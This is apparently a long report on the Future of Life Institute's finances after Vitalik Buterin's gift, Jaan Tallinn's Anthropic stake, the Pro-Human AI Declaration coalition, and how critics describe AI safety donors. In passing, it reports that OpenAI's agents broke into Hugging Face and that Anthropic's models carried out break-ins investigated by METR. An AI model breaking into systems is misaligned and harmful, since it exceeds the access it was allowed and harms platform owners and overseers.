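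Lightcone supplies nearly all of FLI's income and could refuse the next transfer, so in practice FLI has a yearly funder. But in 2022 Lightcone's board consisted of four FLI directors. If they still run it, most of the people who decide whether FLI's plans deserve another $45 million also approved those plans.

Buterin would not necessarily have been a better judge. He has his own programme to promote, and if he had kept control of the money, FLI might have moved towards secure hardware and open-source models because he liked them. FLI would then have depended on one rich person's views, as other AI safety groups do, and been vulnerable in the same way. Two or three independent directors on Lightcone's board could question a change of strategy without wanting the money for projects of their own.

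### Did FLI depart from what Buterin wanted?

His complaint is fair as a description of where FLI's emphasis has moved, as its growing media budget and its newer grantees show.

The word "pivot" could wrongly suggest that FLI dropped the roadmap. Since 2021 FLI has also funded research on nuclear war and AI safety, and grants made up 58% of its spending in 2025. It was already campaigning before the gift, so Buterin could have expected some political work, though not on this scale.

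Buterin couldn't have expected the scale because he thought FLI would get $25 million at most. With that amount, the roadmap would have been a reasonable guide to most of what FLI did. But it wasn't enough to determine what a charity should do with over $500 million, let alone how to respond to ChatGPT and a super PAC with more than $100 million in pledges. FLI would have been a poor steward of the gift if it had followed a 2021 plan to the letter despite these changes.

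The disagreement is evidence both that FLI is independent of Buterin and that it has moved away from the plan it showed him. It is much weaker evidence that FLI betrayed his purpose. He wanted to reduce existential risk, and FLI is still trying to do that, but they disagree about which methods work. Because he had donated based on its roadmap, FLI owed him an explanation for the change, and by his own account it gave him one.

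### Tallinn's vote and his stake in Anthropic

Tallinn has what Buterin lacks, a vote. FLI says that no other donor, past or present, influences its positions.

In 2021, the year of Buterin's gift, Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round, which raised $124 million. Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at a value of about $1.5 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, and Forbes then estimated Tallinn's fortune at more than $20 billion. If half of that is Anthropic stock, a 1% fall in the share price would cost him $100 million, more than twice what FLI spent in 2025.

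FLI accepts no money from governments or AI companies, and it names Anthropic as one it refuses. As FLI states it, the rule covers companies but not their shareholders, so Tallinn could sell Anthropic shares and donate the proceeds. This hasn't mattered much recently, because all donors other than Lightcone gave FLI a total of $40,000 in 2025, including anything Tallinn gave directly. The rule also doesn't cover directors' jobs, such as Krakovna's at Google DeepMind.

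The best evidence on whether Tallinn's investment restrains FLI is a statement that the Center for AI Safety, which FLI has funded, published the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while using a reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. At least 80 prominent people signed it, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026).

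Tegmark and Aguirre were among those who condemned Anthropic, and the Future of Life Institute promoted the statement under its own name in *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Tegmark called Anthropic "the most guilty" of the AI companies racing to recursive self-improvement and asked investors whether the return was worth risking the lives of people they love. Aguirre wanted Anthropic to stop its work on self-improving AI immediately and push for binding laws that would make its competitors stop too.

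Few messages would be less welcome to a large shareholder just before a stock market listing. If Tallinn were using his seat to protect his investment, FLI would probably have kept quiet, or at least waited a week. The episode is also evidence against Buterin's fear that FLI's approach leads to backing one "good-guy" company, since Anthropic would have been the natural choice.

This doesn't prove that FLI's rules work, because Tallinn may agree with his colleagues. He signed FLI's 2023 letter asking for a pause and its 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, and either measure would have hurt Anthropic's business. He said in 2023 that he wasn't sure anyone should be doing the kind of work Anthropic does. The same board might have behaved differently with a director who cared more about his shares.

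The rules seem better suited to other kinds of conflict. The Future of Life Institute's *Conflict of Interest Policy*, adopted on 24 February 2024, is intended to protect FLI when it considers a transaction or arrangement that might privately benefit a director or officer, and to prevent "excess benefit" transactions, in which an insider receives more from a charity than they give in return. These provisions fit a case like the consulting fees FLI paid one of its directors in 2025. A public attack on a company whose shares a director owns is not a transaction in the ordinary sense, and neither is a decision to leave that company out of an advertisement.

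The policy requires everyone who makes decisions for FLI to act in its best interests, and that duty would cover campaigns as well as contracts. But such a general duty depends heavily on the director's own judgement of whether his shares are affecting him. FLI also publishes an AI Safety Index, which grades AI companies on their safety practices, and a good grade could benefit a company's shareholders. FLI could answer most doubts by having Tallinn step aside from any decision that concerns Anthropic and publishing a list of those decisions.

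## Did a second source of money widen the political range of AI safety advocacy?

FLI has built alliances with unions, churches and conservatives, groups well outside the network that Politico described in 2023. Buterin's gift probably paid for most of the staff and meetings behind those alliances. But the new allies had their own disputes with AI companies, and in 2026 politicians in both parties took up the subject largely independently of FLI. The gift has done much less to diversify the field's donors.

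### The New Orleans meeting

In January 2026, FLI gathered about 90 people at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans to agree on a set of principles for AI. Nguyen (2026) reports in The Verge's *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* that FLI kept the guest list secret from attendees until they walked into the room. Nguyen puts the meeting in early January, but FLI's event page, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), gives the dates as 26 to 28 January.

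The event page lists 100 people. Twelve worked for FLI and six for Worldview Studio, which handled the logistics. Of the other 82, only four came from clearly conservative organisations. Two worked at the Heritage Foundation, a Washington think tank, and one edited the journal American Affairs. The fourth was Joe Allen, who covered technology for War Room, the show hosted by former Trump strategist Steve Bannon. At least twice as many came from labour or openly progressive groups, including the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and Progressive Democrats of America. Another seven came from religious organisations, three of them with links to the Latter-day Saints.

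About 5% of the guests were conservatives, which is a small share for a meeting whose organisers wanted to unite left and right, but probably larger than at most AI safety conferences.

FLI invited nobody from the AI industry. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who all now run AI companies, had signed an earlier set of principles that FLI wrote at a 2017 conference in Asilomar, California. Emilia Javorsky, who directs FLI's Futures Program, told Nguyen that FLI left the industry out deliberately because corporate interests tend to take over any discussion they join. The choice must also have made it easier for a union or a parents' group to come, since several of the guests blame these companies for harm to their members or children. FLI could exclude the companies without losing funding because it takes no money from them.

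Max Tegmark did much of the recruiting himself. He invited Allen to New Orleans and to a smaller trial meeting in Manhattan beforehand. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), couldn't attend, but she had talked with Tegmark over several months and helped draft the text.

### What did the allies agree on?

FLI published the Pro-Human AI Declaration on 4 March 2026. It has 33 principles under five headings, according to *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026). Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* gives the number as 34, perhaps because the draft on FLI's event page repeats one principle. The examples below come from that draft.

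| Heading | Examples of what the signatories want |
|---|---|
| Keeping humans in charge | No superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it; an off-switch for powerful systems |
| Avoiding concentration of power | No AI monopolies; no government bailouts for AI companies; broad sharing of the economic benefits |
| Protecting the human experience | Safety tests for chatbots before release, as for drugs; labels on AI-generated content; no products that exploit children's emotional attachment |
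| Human agency and liberty | No legal personhood for AI; protection for free speech and religious practice; a right to delete personal data |
| Responsibility of AI companies | Legal liability for defects; criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm |

Each ally can find its own cause in the text. The Institute for Family Studies gets a principle against AI that supplants families, and unions get one on sharing prosperity. Agreement was easier because the drafters left out how to achieve these goals. The draft doesn't mention taxes, wages or collective bargaining, on which the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and Heritage would almost certainly disagree. It also omits copyright and the electricity that data centres use. Signatories had to agree only "with the spirit" of the principles. It is therefore not very surprising that, as Nguyen reports, 94% of attendees approved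 even the least popular principle.

FLI got a teachers' union and a family-policy institute to endorse a ban on superintelligence, a radical demand that has little to do with the daily work of either group. This is the best evidence in the Declaration that FLI widened the politics of AI safety and did not just adopt its allies' causes.

FLI had already tried out this demand alone in its October 2025 statement on superintelligence. The first signatories included Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and five Nobel laureates. Bannon, Beck and Rice later endorsed the Declaration, but they had already joined the alliance by signing the statement. New Orleans added organisations, which have members, budgets and people who can visit a legislator's office.

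Few people inside the leading AI companies signed the October 2025 superintelligence statement. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) counts six signatories among staff at Anthropic, five at Google DeepMind and four at OpenAI, none of them in leadership. Peng Zhang of the Chinese developer z.AI was the only chief executive to sign from the eight companies it checked.

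FLI also wanted to show that support for the Declaration extended beyond the people in the room. Tavern Research surveyed 1,004 likely voters for FLI on 19 and 20 February 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026). Respondents chose between opposing statements, and 83% agreed that "Humanity must remain in control of AI". Even the weakest results, on monopolies and concentrated control, reached 69%, Nguyen reports. The margin of error is about three points, so sampling error doesn't explain these majorities. But few people would choose the opposite of staying in control, and the published results don't show how many would accept slower progress or higher prices to get what they said they wanted.

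### Which of the allies had FLI's money?

Most of the endorsing organisations are not on FLI's published lists of institutional grants. The Declaration's website, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), shows the logos of 41 organisations besides FLI. Two of them, the Center for Humane Technology and the Utah faith project Organized Intelligence, are on FLI's grant lists for 2023 to 2025.

The Institute for Family Studies is probably a third. It fits FLI's description of the institute behind "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI", which FLI funded in 2025. If so, FLI was paying the best-known conservative organisation on the list. The funding doesn't make the institute's support insincere. Michael Toscano, who runs its technology programme, accused Silicon Valley and the federal government of "a transhumanist project to supplant the human person", which is much stronger language than anything in FLI's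 advertisements. The institute also reposted the opening of Nguyen's article on its website the day the Declaration came out, so it was not embarrassed by the association.

The number of grantees is probably higher than three, since FLI may have made other grants through its open calls, through its donor-advised fund or in 2026. But FLI has not named any grant to the AFT, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Progressive Democrats of America or the Congress of Christian Leaders, which are the endorsers that make the coalition unusual. The unions, at least, have income from members' dues.

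FLI's grantees were more common among the guests in New Orleans. At least ten organisations that had received FLI money sent someone, including Encode, the Foresight Institute, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) and Joseph Gordon-Levitt's company HITRECORD. Eight of the ten don't appear among the logos on the Declaration's website, so FLI evidently didn't require its grantees to endorse the Declaration.

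The gift mattered more because of what it let FLI do itself. Judging by his title, Wes McEnany works full-time or nearly full-time on labour outreach, and Brian Boyd, a moral theologian, is FLI's liaison to American religious groups. Will Jones, who leads its religious engagement, describes religious communities on the event page as "influential avenues for change" for building bipartisan momentum. FLI had a small staff before the gift, but it could hardly have paid for this much outreach as well. It could not have afforded the meeting either. If FLI paid $3,000 for each of the 82 guests' travel, rooms and meals, the total was about $246,000, more than half of what it spent in all of 2020.

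### Conservatives and Republican officials

FLI has more support from conservative broadcasters and religious leaders than from conservative organisations. Besides Bannon and Beck, the endorsers include Johnnie Moore of the Congress of Christian Leaders and Walter Kim, who heads the National Association of Evangelicals. Heritage sent two people to New Orleans, but neither its logo nor that of American Affairs is on the Declaration's website. Individuals can sign more quickly than think tanks, which have to consider their donors and their friends in the administration.

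Among FLI's staff, Boyd has the clearest links to the right. He advises The New Atlantis, a journal of technology and ethics, and is lead author for an AI ethics council at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. These links are scholarly, and he may not consider himself a conservative.

The most important Republican to have worked with FLI is Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida. FLI announced on 9 March 2026 that he had directed state agencies to work with it on a training curriculum for crisis counsellors and a statewide form for reporting harm from AI. Both concern AI companion apps, chatbots that people use as friends or partners. Directing agencies to help is a greater commitment than signing a letter, but the work is about family safety, and the announcement does not commit DeSantis to FLI's views on superintelligence.

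Hardin's release names no serving elected official of either party among the Declaration's endorsers. Rice has left government, and Ralph Nader never held elected office. FLI's coalition includes a wide range of people who speak to voters, but far fewer legislators.

### Would the alliance have formed without the gift?

Weingarten gave a good reason to think that a similar coalition would have formed without FLI's money. She found that FLI's views resembled the AFT's guardrails for AI in schools, and told Nguyen, "We've been on parallel tracks for quite a while without knowing it." Other guests had reasons for attending that were unrelated to funding. Joann Bogard, who represented a group of bereaved parents, lost her 15-year-old son in 2019 after he tried a "choking challenge" spreading on social media.

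The discussions in New Orleans also went well beyond FLI's usual subjects. *Keep the Future Human*, Richardson's account for the G20 Interfaith Forum, describes sessions on unions, manufacturing, despair among young men and "digital feudalism", the idea that a few platforms now own the land everyone else lives on. Religious participants wanted help with young people and jobs. FLI was connecting its own concerns to ones people already had at least as much as it was persuading them to adopt new ones.

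Local opposition was growing too. Chow and Booth report in *The People vs AI* that nearly 200 activists from both parties gathered in Virginia to oppose AI and the data centres it needs. People who can see a data centre from their houses have a reason to organise even if they have never heard of FLI.

Public attention rose much faster later in 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July and the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 9 September, warning that AI could cause human extinction. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge in public interest within days. The pollster David Shor, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, found that the importance voters give to AI grew as much in one week as in the whole year before, though it still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues.

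These events weaken any claim that FLI's coalition caused what politicians did in the autumn, though they can't explain the Declaration, which FLI published four months before the Hugging Face attack. Josh Hawley, a very conservative Republican from Missouri, brought a slide about Hugging Face to a Senate subcommittee hearing on rogue AI. The witnesses Mowshowitz names include the heads of the AI testing organisations METR and Apollo Research, but nobody from FLI. One observer he quotes thought every senator present wanted stricter liability and new legislation. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, had become worried by reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

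### Humans First, a similar alliance with less money

CAIS also tried to build a left-right alliance at about the same time. An organiser of its project, Humans First, told NBC News that the project began with a loan from CAIS, which it was to repay from donations (*MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*). Its staff included Jeremy Ornstein, formerly of the climate group Sunrise Movement; Alexander McCoy, who had helped organise events for Kamala Harris; and Amy Kremer, a co-founder of Women for Trump. About 75 people came to its meeting in a Manhattan church in March 2026.

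A month later the alliance had ended, and Humans First relaunched as a conservative group under Kremer. She told the Washington Examiner that cooperation had been a great idea in theory but "in reality, it just wasn't going to work". She said the left and right use different words and work differently (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026).

This doesn't clearly show what happens without FLI, because CAIS had received an FLI grant in 2023, and both Ornstein and Allen, who became a senior fellow at Humans First, had been in New Orleans. The Examiner also traced the project's early funding to Open Philanthropy. Kremer replied that Moskovitz hadn't given CAIS money for several years and that Humans First had never taken any from him.

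The comparison still suggests that an alliance across party lines can start without hundreds of millions of dollars but is hard to run as a single organisation. FLI asked much less of its allies. The AFT and the Institute for Family Studies could endorse the same text and then return to their separate campaigns, without sharing a leader, a mailing list or a slogan.

Humans First may also have gained influence on the right by giving up support on the left. In May, more than 60 Trump loyalists signed its letter asking the president to have the government examine and approve the most powerful new AI models before release. Kremer had also led a group to the office of Florida's House speaker to demand a vote on DeSantis's AI bill, according to Spitfire News. FLI and Humans First were therefore both supporting DeSantis's cause, though only FLI had a large fortune to spend on it.

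Unions, churches and some conservatives would probably still have turned against AI companies by 2026 without the gift, but fewer would have done it together, because somebody had to pay people to find them, introduce them and write a text they could all sign.

### What the MisAnthropic statement tests

If a second funder makes advocates more independent, groups with FLI's money should find it easier to criticise a company that other donors like. CAIS provided a test on 18 November 2026 when it released *The MisAnthropic Statement*, an attack on Anthropic. Tegmark, Aguirre and Jason Van Beek, FLI's chief government affairs officer, signed it.

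Dan Hendrycks, who runs CAIS, told Gizmodo that some organisations agreed in private but did not sign because they feared for their relationships or funding, according to Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026). CAIS made a broader claim in its newsletter, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, that people in AI safety avoid criticising Anthropic "for fear of losing future funding or career opportunities".

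The fear is plausible because Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their equity, which the stock market listing made far more valuable, and groups hoping for some of that money have a reason to stay quiet. But CAIS exaggerates when it calls Anthropic's leadership "roughly" the field's only funder, since Coefficient Giving, SFF and FLI all make large grants. Hendrycks also named no organisation, and the organiser of a statement has an obvious interest in believing that people who declined to sign it secretly agreed with him.

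Some people declined to sign because they objected to the statement itself. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert told Gizmodo that he found the text too strong, Exame reports. Anthropic did not immediately answer The National's request for comment, but it had already defended the policy change in dispute. In February it dropped its promise to halt development on its own if safeguards were missing, arguing that if it stopped alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace. Its record on California legislation is mixed. It never formally supported SB 1047, though it said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and in 2025 it backed SB 53, a transparency law. Someone who knew this could reasonably refuse to sign an unqualified statement that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

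The list of signatories provides only weak evidence that FLI's money helps people speak more freely. Hendrycks and Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology both lead organisations that FLI funded in 2023. Nobody from FAR AI, the Alignment Research Center or Redwood Research, which FLI funded the same year, was among the 92 people listed on the first day. About half of the 92 were academics, many of them senior professors whose salaries don't depend on any AI safety funder. A secure income seems to help people speak freely, but FLI is a minor source of that income.

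The statement, like the Declaration, united people with opposing views, but the mix of signatories was different. Guillaume Verdon and George Hotz, who want faster AI development, signed alongside the leaders of PauseAI, who want it to stop. Joe Allen also signed, but the first day's list had no one from the AFT, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the Institute for Family Studies or the Congress of Christian Leaders. They may not have been asked, or may have seen no reason to single out one company. Either way, FLI cannot count on its new allies to join every campaign it takes up.

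### A wider coalition with few new donors

A coalition can include many kinds of people and still depend on one fortune for its organisers. Even with the AFT as a signatory, FLI's outreach staff, polls and advertisements all draw on the money from Buterin's tokens.

Two other wealthy backers have moved closer to FLI. Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, sent two people to New Orleans, and its chief executive endorsed the Declaration. Frank McCourt, the founder of Project Liberty, co-founded the Pro-Human AI Coalition with Aguirre and others. The coalition has more than 50 member organisations and works on policy, messaging and alternative AI systems. Its executive director, Lara Galinsky, attended the New Orleans meeting as Project Liberty's head of partnerships. FLI may have helped bring these donors into the same alliance, but both had their own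 technology programmes, so Buterin's gift did not make them funders.

The unions and membership groups bring an independence that another philanthropist could not. Teachers pay the AFT's dues, and neither Moskovitz nor Tallinn can withdraw that money. The campaign group Ekō, which claims 23 million members, is collecting public signatures for the Declaration, whose organisers plan to deliver it to policymakers and company executives (Ekō's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026)). Such groups can keep pressing for AI laws after a grant ends, but they will press hardest on the issues their members care about, and for most groups the main issue is unlikely to be superintelligence.

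## How have critics used the gift?

Critics have made little use of Buterin's gift. Those who write about FLI alone name him as its patron. Since late 2025, though, most attacks have been on AI safety as a whole. In these, critics usually focus on Dustin Moskovitz and treat FLI, if they mention it, as part of his network. There is little sign so far that FLI has lost allies or access because of these attacks.

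### Politico's report on the gift

In March 2024 Brendan Bordelon, the Politico reporter who had written about Open Philanthropy's congressional fellows, covered FLI in *The little-known AI group that got $660 million*. The conservative Capital Research Center cites him in its InfluenceWatch profile, *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*, for the size of Buterin's gift and for an objection to FLI's policies.

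Bordelon's headline figure is close to what the tokens were worth on arrival, over a fifth more than FLI raised by selling them.

Critics object that the limits FLI proposed on open-source AI would protect the largest companies by making it harder for start-ups to compete. This objection doesn't depend on who funds FLI. Safety tests have fixed costs, so if a law required tests costing $5 million, a start-up with $50 million in revenue would spend 10% of it on them, while a company with $10 billion would spend 0.05%. FLI takes no money from AI companies, which is a good reply to anyone who thinks they are paying it to protect them, but a law can favour large companies even if none of them asked for it. A better reply is that a law can apply to the largest models alone, as SB 1047 would have done.

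InfluenceWatch lists the Musk Foundation among FLI's past funders. It also reports that FLI's 2023 income was $624,714, including $600,000 from one individual, and that Buterin's money covered the rest of FLI's costs. This fits the audited accounts if Lightcone's transfer is left out. InfluenceWatch's profile is probably the most accurate critical account of FLI's funding.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

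In 2025 OpenAI looked into a different donor, Musk, who was suing the company. In connection with the case, it sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) to non-profits that had criticised it, and by October at least seven had revealed that they received one. FLI was among them, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, an article in The Verge, and in many of the subpoenas OpenAI seemed to be asking whether Musk funded the group or was involved with it. OpenAI probably asked FLI this too, since Musk had pledged it $10 million in 2015. But Buterin's tokens brought in 54 times that amount, so even a complete answer about Musk would have accounted for very little of FLI's money.

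The other recipients had much weaker links to Musk, and Encode denied having any. In one case the trail led to an elderly couple who had named their company after their street, which was once called Tesla Street. They told a reporter that "Elon doesn't know anything about it," a remark The Decoder repeated.

In its lawsuit with Musk, OpenAI could reasonably ask whether he was paying for a campaign against it, but some of its demands are harder to explain that way. Nathan Calvin, Encode's lawyer, said OpenAI wanted his communications with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees about SB 53, the state's AI transparency law. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that he called the lawsuit a pretext for intimidation. An OpenAI executive replied on X that there was "a lot more to the story" than the non-profits claimed.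 Musk had lost the case by May 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73*.

Buterin's gift may have helped FLI here, because FLI could afford lawyers, though it hasn't published what the subpoena cost.

### A network with Moskovitz at its centre

In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Donald Trump's adviser on AI and crypto, accused a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of a $1 billion plot to turn Americans against AI. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) lists Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried as the backers in Sacks's account. Bankman-Fried founded the crypto exchange FTX and is serving 25 years for stealing billions of dollars from its customers.

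Sacks's evidence was a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents thought that AI's benefits outweigh its harms, compared with 39% of Americans. Donations to American non-profits are only one of many possible causes of that gap, because the two countries also differ in their media, job markets and governments. A better test would be whether Americans who saw the groups' material became more worried than similar people who didn't.

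Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a writer who has mapped hundreds of groups concerned with existential risk. She traces much of their money to four donors: Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried. She puts their combined giving at more than $1 billion and calls Open Philanthropy "by far" the largest source. These claims are hard to reconcile with Buterin's gift, from which FLI raised roughly $540 million. If the total is only a little over $1 billion and includes that money, less than half is left for the other three donors, and Open Philanthropy can't be the largest source by far. Either the total is much higher or Weiss-Blatt left out most of the gift.

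Open Philanthropy replied that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage AI's risks and gain its benefits. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the groups are more fragmented than Sacks suggests, and that a risk isn't less serious because some rich people believe in it. He is right on the second point. But Weiss-Blatt also claims that the movement is "top down", and that could still be true of a large number of groups if a few donors pay for most of them.

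The conservative Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, also from late 2025, is about Tarbell, a journalism non-profit that FLI and others fund. Tarbell pays the salaries of fellows who work as reporters at outlets such as Bloomberg and NBC News. The article never mentions Buterin. The Examiner wrote that FLI "is itself funded by Open Philanthropy", but Open Philanthropy's last known grant to FLI was in 2019, and its grants to FLI total about 0.3% of what FLI raised from Buterin's tokens.

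The Examiner had a better point about conflicts of interest. NBC's Tarbell fellow wrote about OpenAI's legal tactics against its critics, including FLI, which helps fund Tarbell. NBC disclosed the funding, and Tarbell says its donors have no editorial control. Even so, an editor could have assigned the story to another reporter.

### The Bull Moose Project's $43 billion

In spring 2026 the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, published a report on effective altruism and Anthropic. Its summary, *The $43 Billion Machine*, describes a network with Moskovitz "at the center". The other funders it names are LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and Bankman-Fried. It lists FLI among "front groups, captive think tanks, and fiscal sponsors", alongside the Center for AI Safety and the Tides Foundation, but doesn't mention Buterin.

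About 86% of the $43 billion has not yet been given. The summary's total includes $5.9 billion already spent and $37.8 billion in public commitments, mostly pledges by Anthropic's founders. Much of the committed money could go to causes unrelated to AI or elections.

Bull Moose and the New York Post also used the same statistic in three different ways:

- In the summary, the network's political giving exceeds $611 million, and 99.8% of it went to Democrats.
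- Buzzetti, in *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report*, applies the 99.8% only to political donations by Anthropic's founders, board and employees.
- In the New York Post's version, quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, the $611 million went to candidates, "dark money groups" and AI safety organisations such as FLI, and 99.8% of the candidates were Democrats.

If the total includes grants to FLI, as the Post reports, then the summary is wrong that almost all of it went to Democrats. Buzzetti, Bull Moose's president, also claims that the groups have spent $6 billion supporting Democrats and left-wing causes, almost ten times the political giving in his own summary. Most of the difference is $3.9 billion in grants from Coefficient Giving, which also funds causes like global health.

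The description of FLI is wrong about its money, very little of which came from Moskovitz and none of which comes from Anthropic. It is also misleading about FLI's politics, because FLI funds a family-policy project and works with Florida's Republican governor. Florida is one of the states where Bull Moose accuses the network of copying California's AI law.

According to the technology blog Pixel Envy, Bull Moose shares an address and financial connections with the Conservative Partnership Institute, which is overseen by Trump's former chief of staff and received $1 million from Trump. For its article on the report, the Post interviewed the head of Build American AI without telling readers that the AI industry's super PAC backs the group. None of this shows that an AI company paid for the report.

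### The attacks of September and November 2026

Jacob Coxon's post about leaving Anthropic drew more than 100 million views within days. Fortune (2026) compares this with 6.1 million for a similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024. Opponents of regulation responded mainly by attacking effective altruism. Forlini reports that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, complained of its "sanctimonious rhetoric" and that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, called its ideology "dangerous". Neither official names a donor in the quoted remarks. The Pentagon was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, which it had designated a supply-chain risk. The movement was also an easy political target, since 70% of the members surveyed in 2024 leaned left.

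According to the Free Press Journal's *'Attempted Coup'*, Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, used Bankman-Fried as a warning that the movement's language can hide self-interest. Sankar has an interest too, since Palantir sells AI software to the military and one of its co-founders backs Leading the Future.

The most detailed attack came from the commentator Alexander Muse, who publishes as Amuse on X. He noticed that staff of three advocacy groups had shared Coxon's post within 15 minutes. Tallinn's SFF had recommended $516,000 for one of the groups, Encode, and more than $2 million for another, the AI Futures Project. Muse argued that Tallinn "sits on both sides of the story" because he also led an early investment in Anthropic. This is true, but Muse admits that no document shows Tallinn directing a post.

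Muse's evidence for coordination is weaker than he thinks. By his own timeline, the Wall Street Journal published the story 18 minutes before Coxon posted, so people who follow AI news for a living could have been waiting for the post. It is also hard to see what an Anthropic shareholder would gain from a post accusing Anthropic of gambling with human lives.

Two writers who were looking for suspicious connections missed Buterin's money. Muse mentions neither FLI nor Buterin, although FLI, on whose board Tallinn sits, has also funded Encode. Blaze Media's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) attacks METR, the organisation that Anthropic had asked to investigate its models' break-ins, as a spin-off of the Alignment Research Center with ties to effective altruism. It doesn't mention that FLI's 2023 grant to that centre was for the team that became METR.

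After the MisAnthropic statement in November, the newsletter The Dossier attacked FLI by name but did not mention any patron. It divided "AI doomers" into people who want Anthropic to win and a "shutdown faction" that includes FLI. This is more accurate than Bull Moose's account, which puts FLI and Anthropic on the same side. The Dossier was less accurate about the 2023 pause letter, which it described as a demand that the American government impose a moratorium. Its signatories first asked the laboratories to stop voluntarily and wanted governments to step in only if they didn't.

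The Dossier proposes open-source AI as a check on concentrated power. Buterin, FLI's largest donor, had made a similar argument against FLI in March, so The Dossier could have quoted him in support.

### Whom do critics name?

The table lists one text or statement from each of eleven critics. The entries for Politico, Sacks, Weiss-Blatt, Sankar and the Pentagon officials come from other outlets' accounts.

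| Date | Critic | Interest or backing | Patrons named | How FLI is described | What is accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Politico | None evident | Buterin | "Little-known AI group" | The gift, though the sum is its value on arrival |
| 2024 | InfluenceWatch | Conservative research centre | Buterin, Musk | Advocacy and research group | Most of its account of FLI's income |
| November 2025 | Sacks | Venture capitalist, White House adviser | Moskovitz, Bankman-Fried | Not named | Moskovitz is the largest funder |
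| November 2025 | Weiss-Blatt | None evident | Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin, Bankman-Fried | Not named | The donors, though the totals are doubtful |
| Late 2025 | Washington Examiner | Conservative outlet | Moskovitz | Funded by Open Philanthropy | FLI does fund Tarbell |
| Spring 2026 | Bull Moose Project | Ties to a pro-Trump institute | Moskovitz, Hoffman, Hastings, Bankman-Fried | Front group or captive think tank | Moskovitz's importance to the field, but not to FLI |
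| September 2026 | Pentagon officials | Legal fight with Anthropic | None | Not named | Many people in AI safety came from effective altruism |
| September 2026 | Sankar | Palantir executive | Bankman-Fried | Not named | Bankman-Fried's fraud |
| September 2026 | Blaze Media | Conservative outlet | None | Not named | METR's origins |
| September 2026 | Amuse on X | Political commentator | Tallinn, Moskovitz | Not named | Tallinn's two roles |
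| November 2026 | The Dossier | Conservative newsletter | None | Part of a "shutdown faction" | FLI's opposition to Anthropic |

Of the eleven critics, five name Moskovitz, four name Bankman-Fried, three name Buterin and two name Tallinn. Musk, Hoffman and Hastings are each named once, and three critics name nobody.

Three critics in the sample mention Buterin. Two of them, Politico and InfluenceWatch, did so in 2024 pieces about FLI itself. Of the nine later critics, only Weiss-Blatt names him, as one of four donors in the same movement. Nobody in the sample presents him as a patron with different aims from Moskovitz's.

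The eleven texts are a very small sample, and not a random one. Even if the nine later texts were a random sample, one mention in nine would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to 48%. The critics also borrow from one another. Sacks used Weiss-Blatt's research, Muse used Sacks's timeline, The Dossier praised Weiss-Blatt, and Blaze Media took its facts about METR from the New York Post. Because the critics aren't independent, their agreement about Moskovitz is weaker evidence than it looks, as is agreement among groups that share a funder.

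The totals also depend on which texts are counted. Two other 2026 articles in The Dossier do name Moskovitz. *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* traces Tarbell's funding to him and Cari Tuna, and *Astroturf and EA Dollars* connects him to Humans First through more than $12 million in grants to the Center for AI Safety. Counting both would raise Moskovitz's total to seven and leave Buterin's at three.

### Criticism from researchers and the left

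Critics on the left and in universities care less about which billionaire pays than about rich donors deciding which dangers of AI matter. Émile Torres, a philosopher, accuses FLI of sharing the AI industry's dream of an immortal, space-colonising species, and of differing only in its worry about what might go wrong on the way. In 2023 several researchers disowned FLI's pause letter, which had cited their work. According to InfluenceWatch's summary, they objected to putting future threats ahead of immediate ones such as job losses, and saw the real danger as the power of technology companies over governments.

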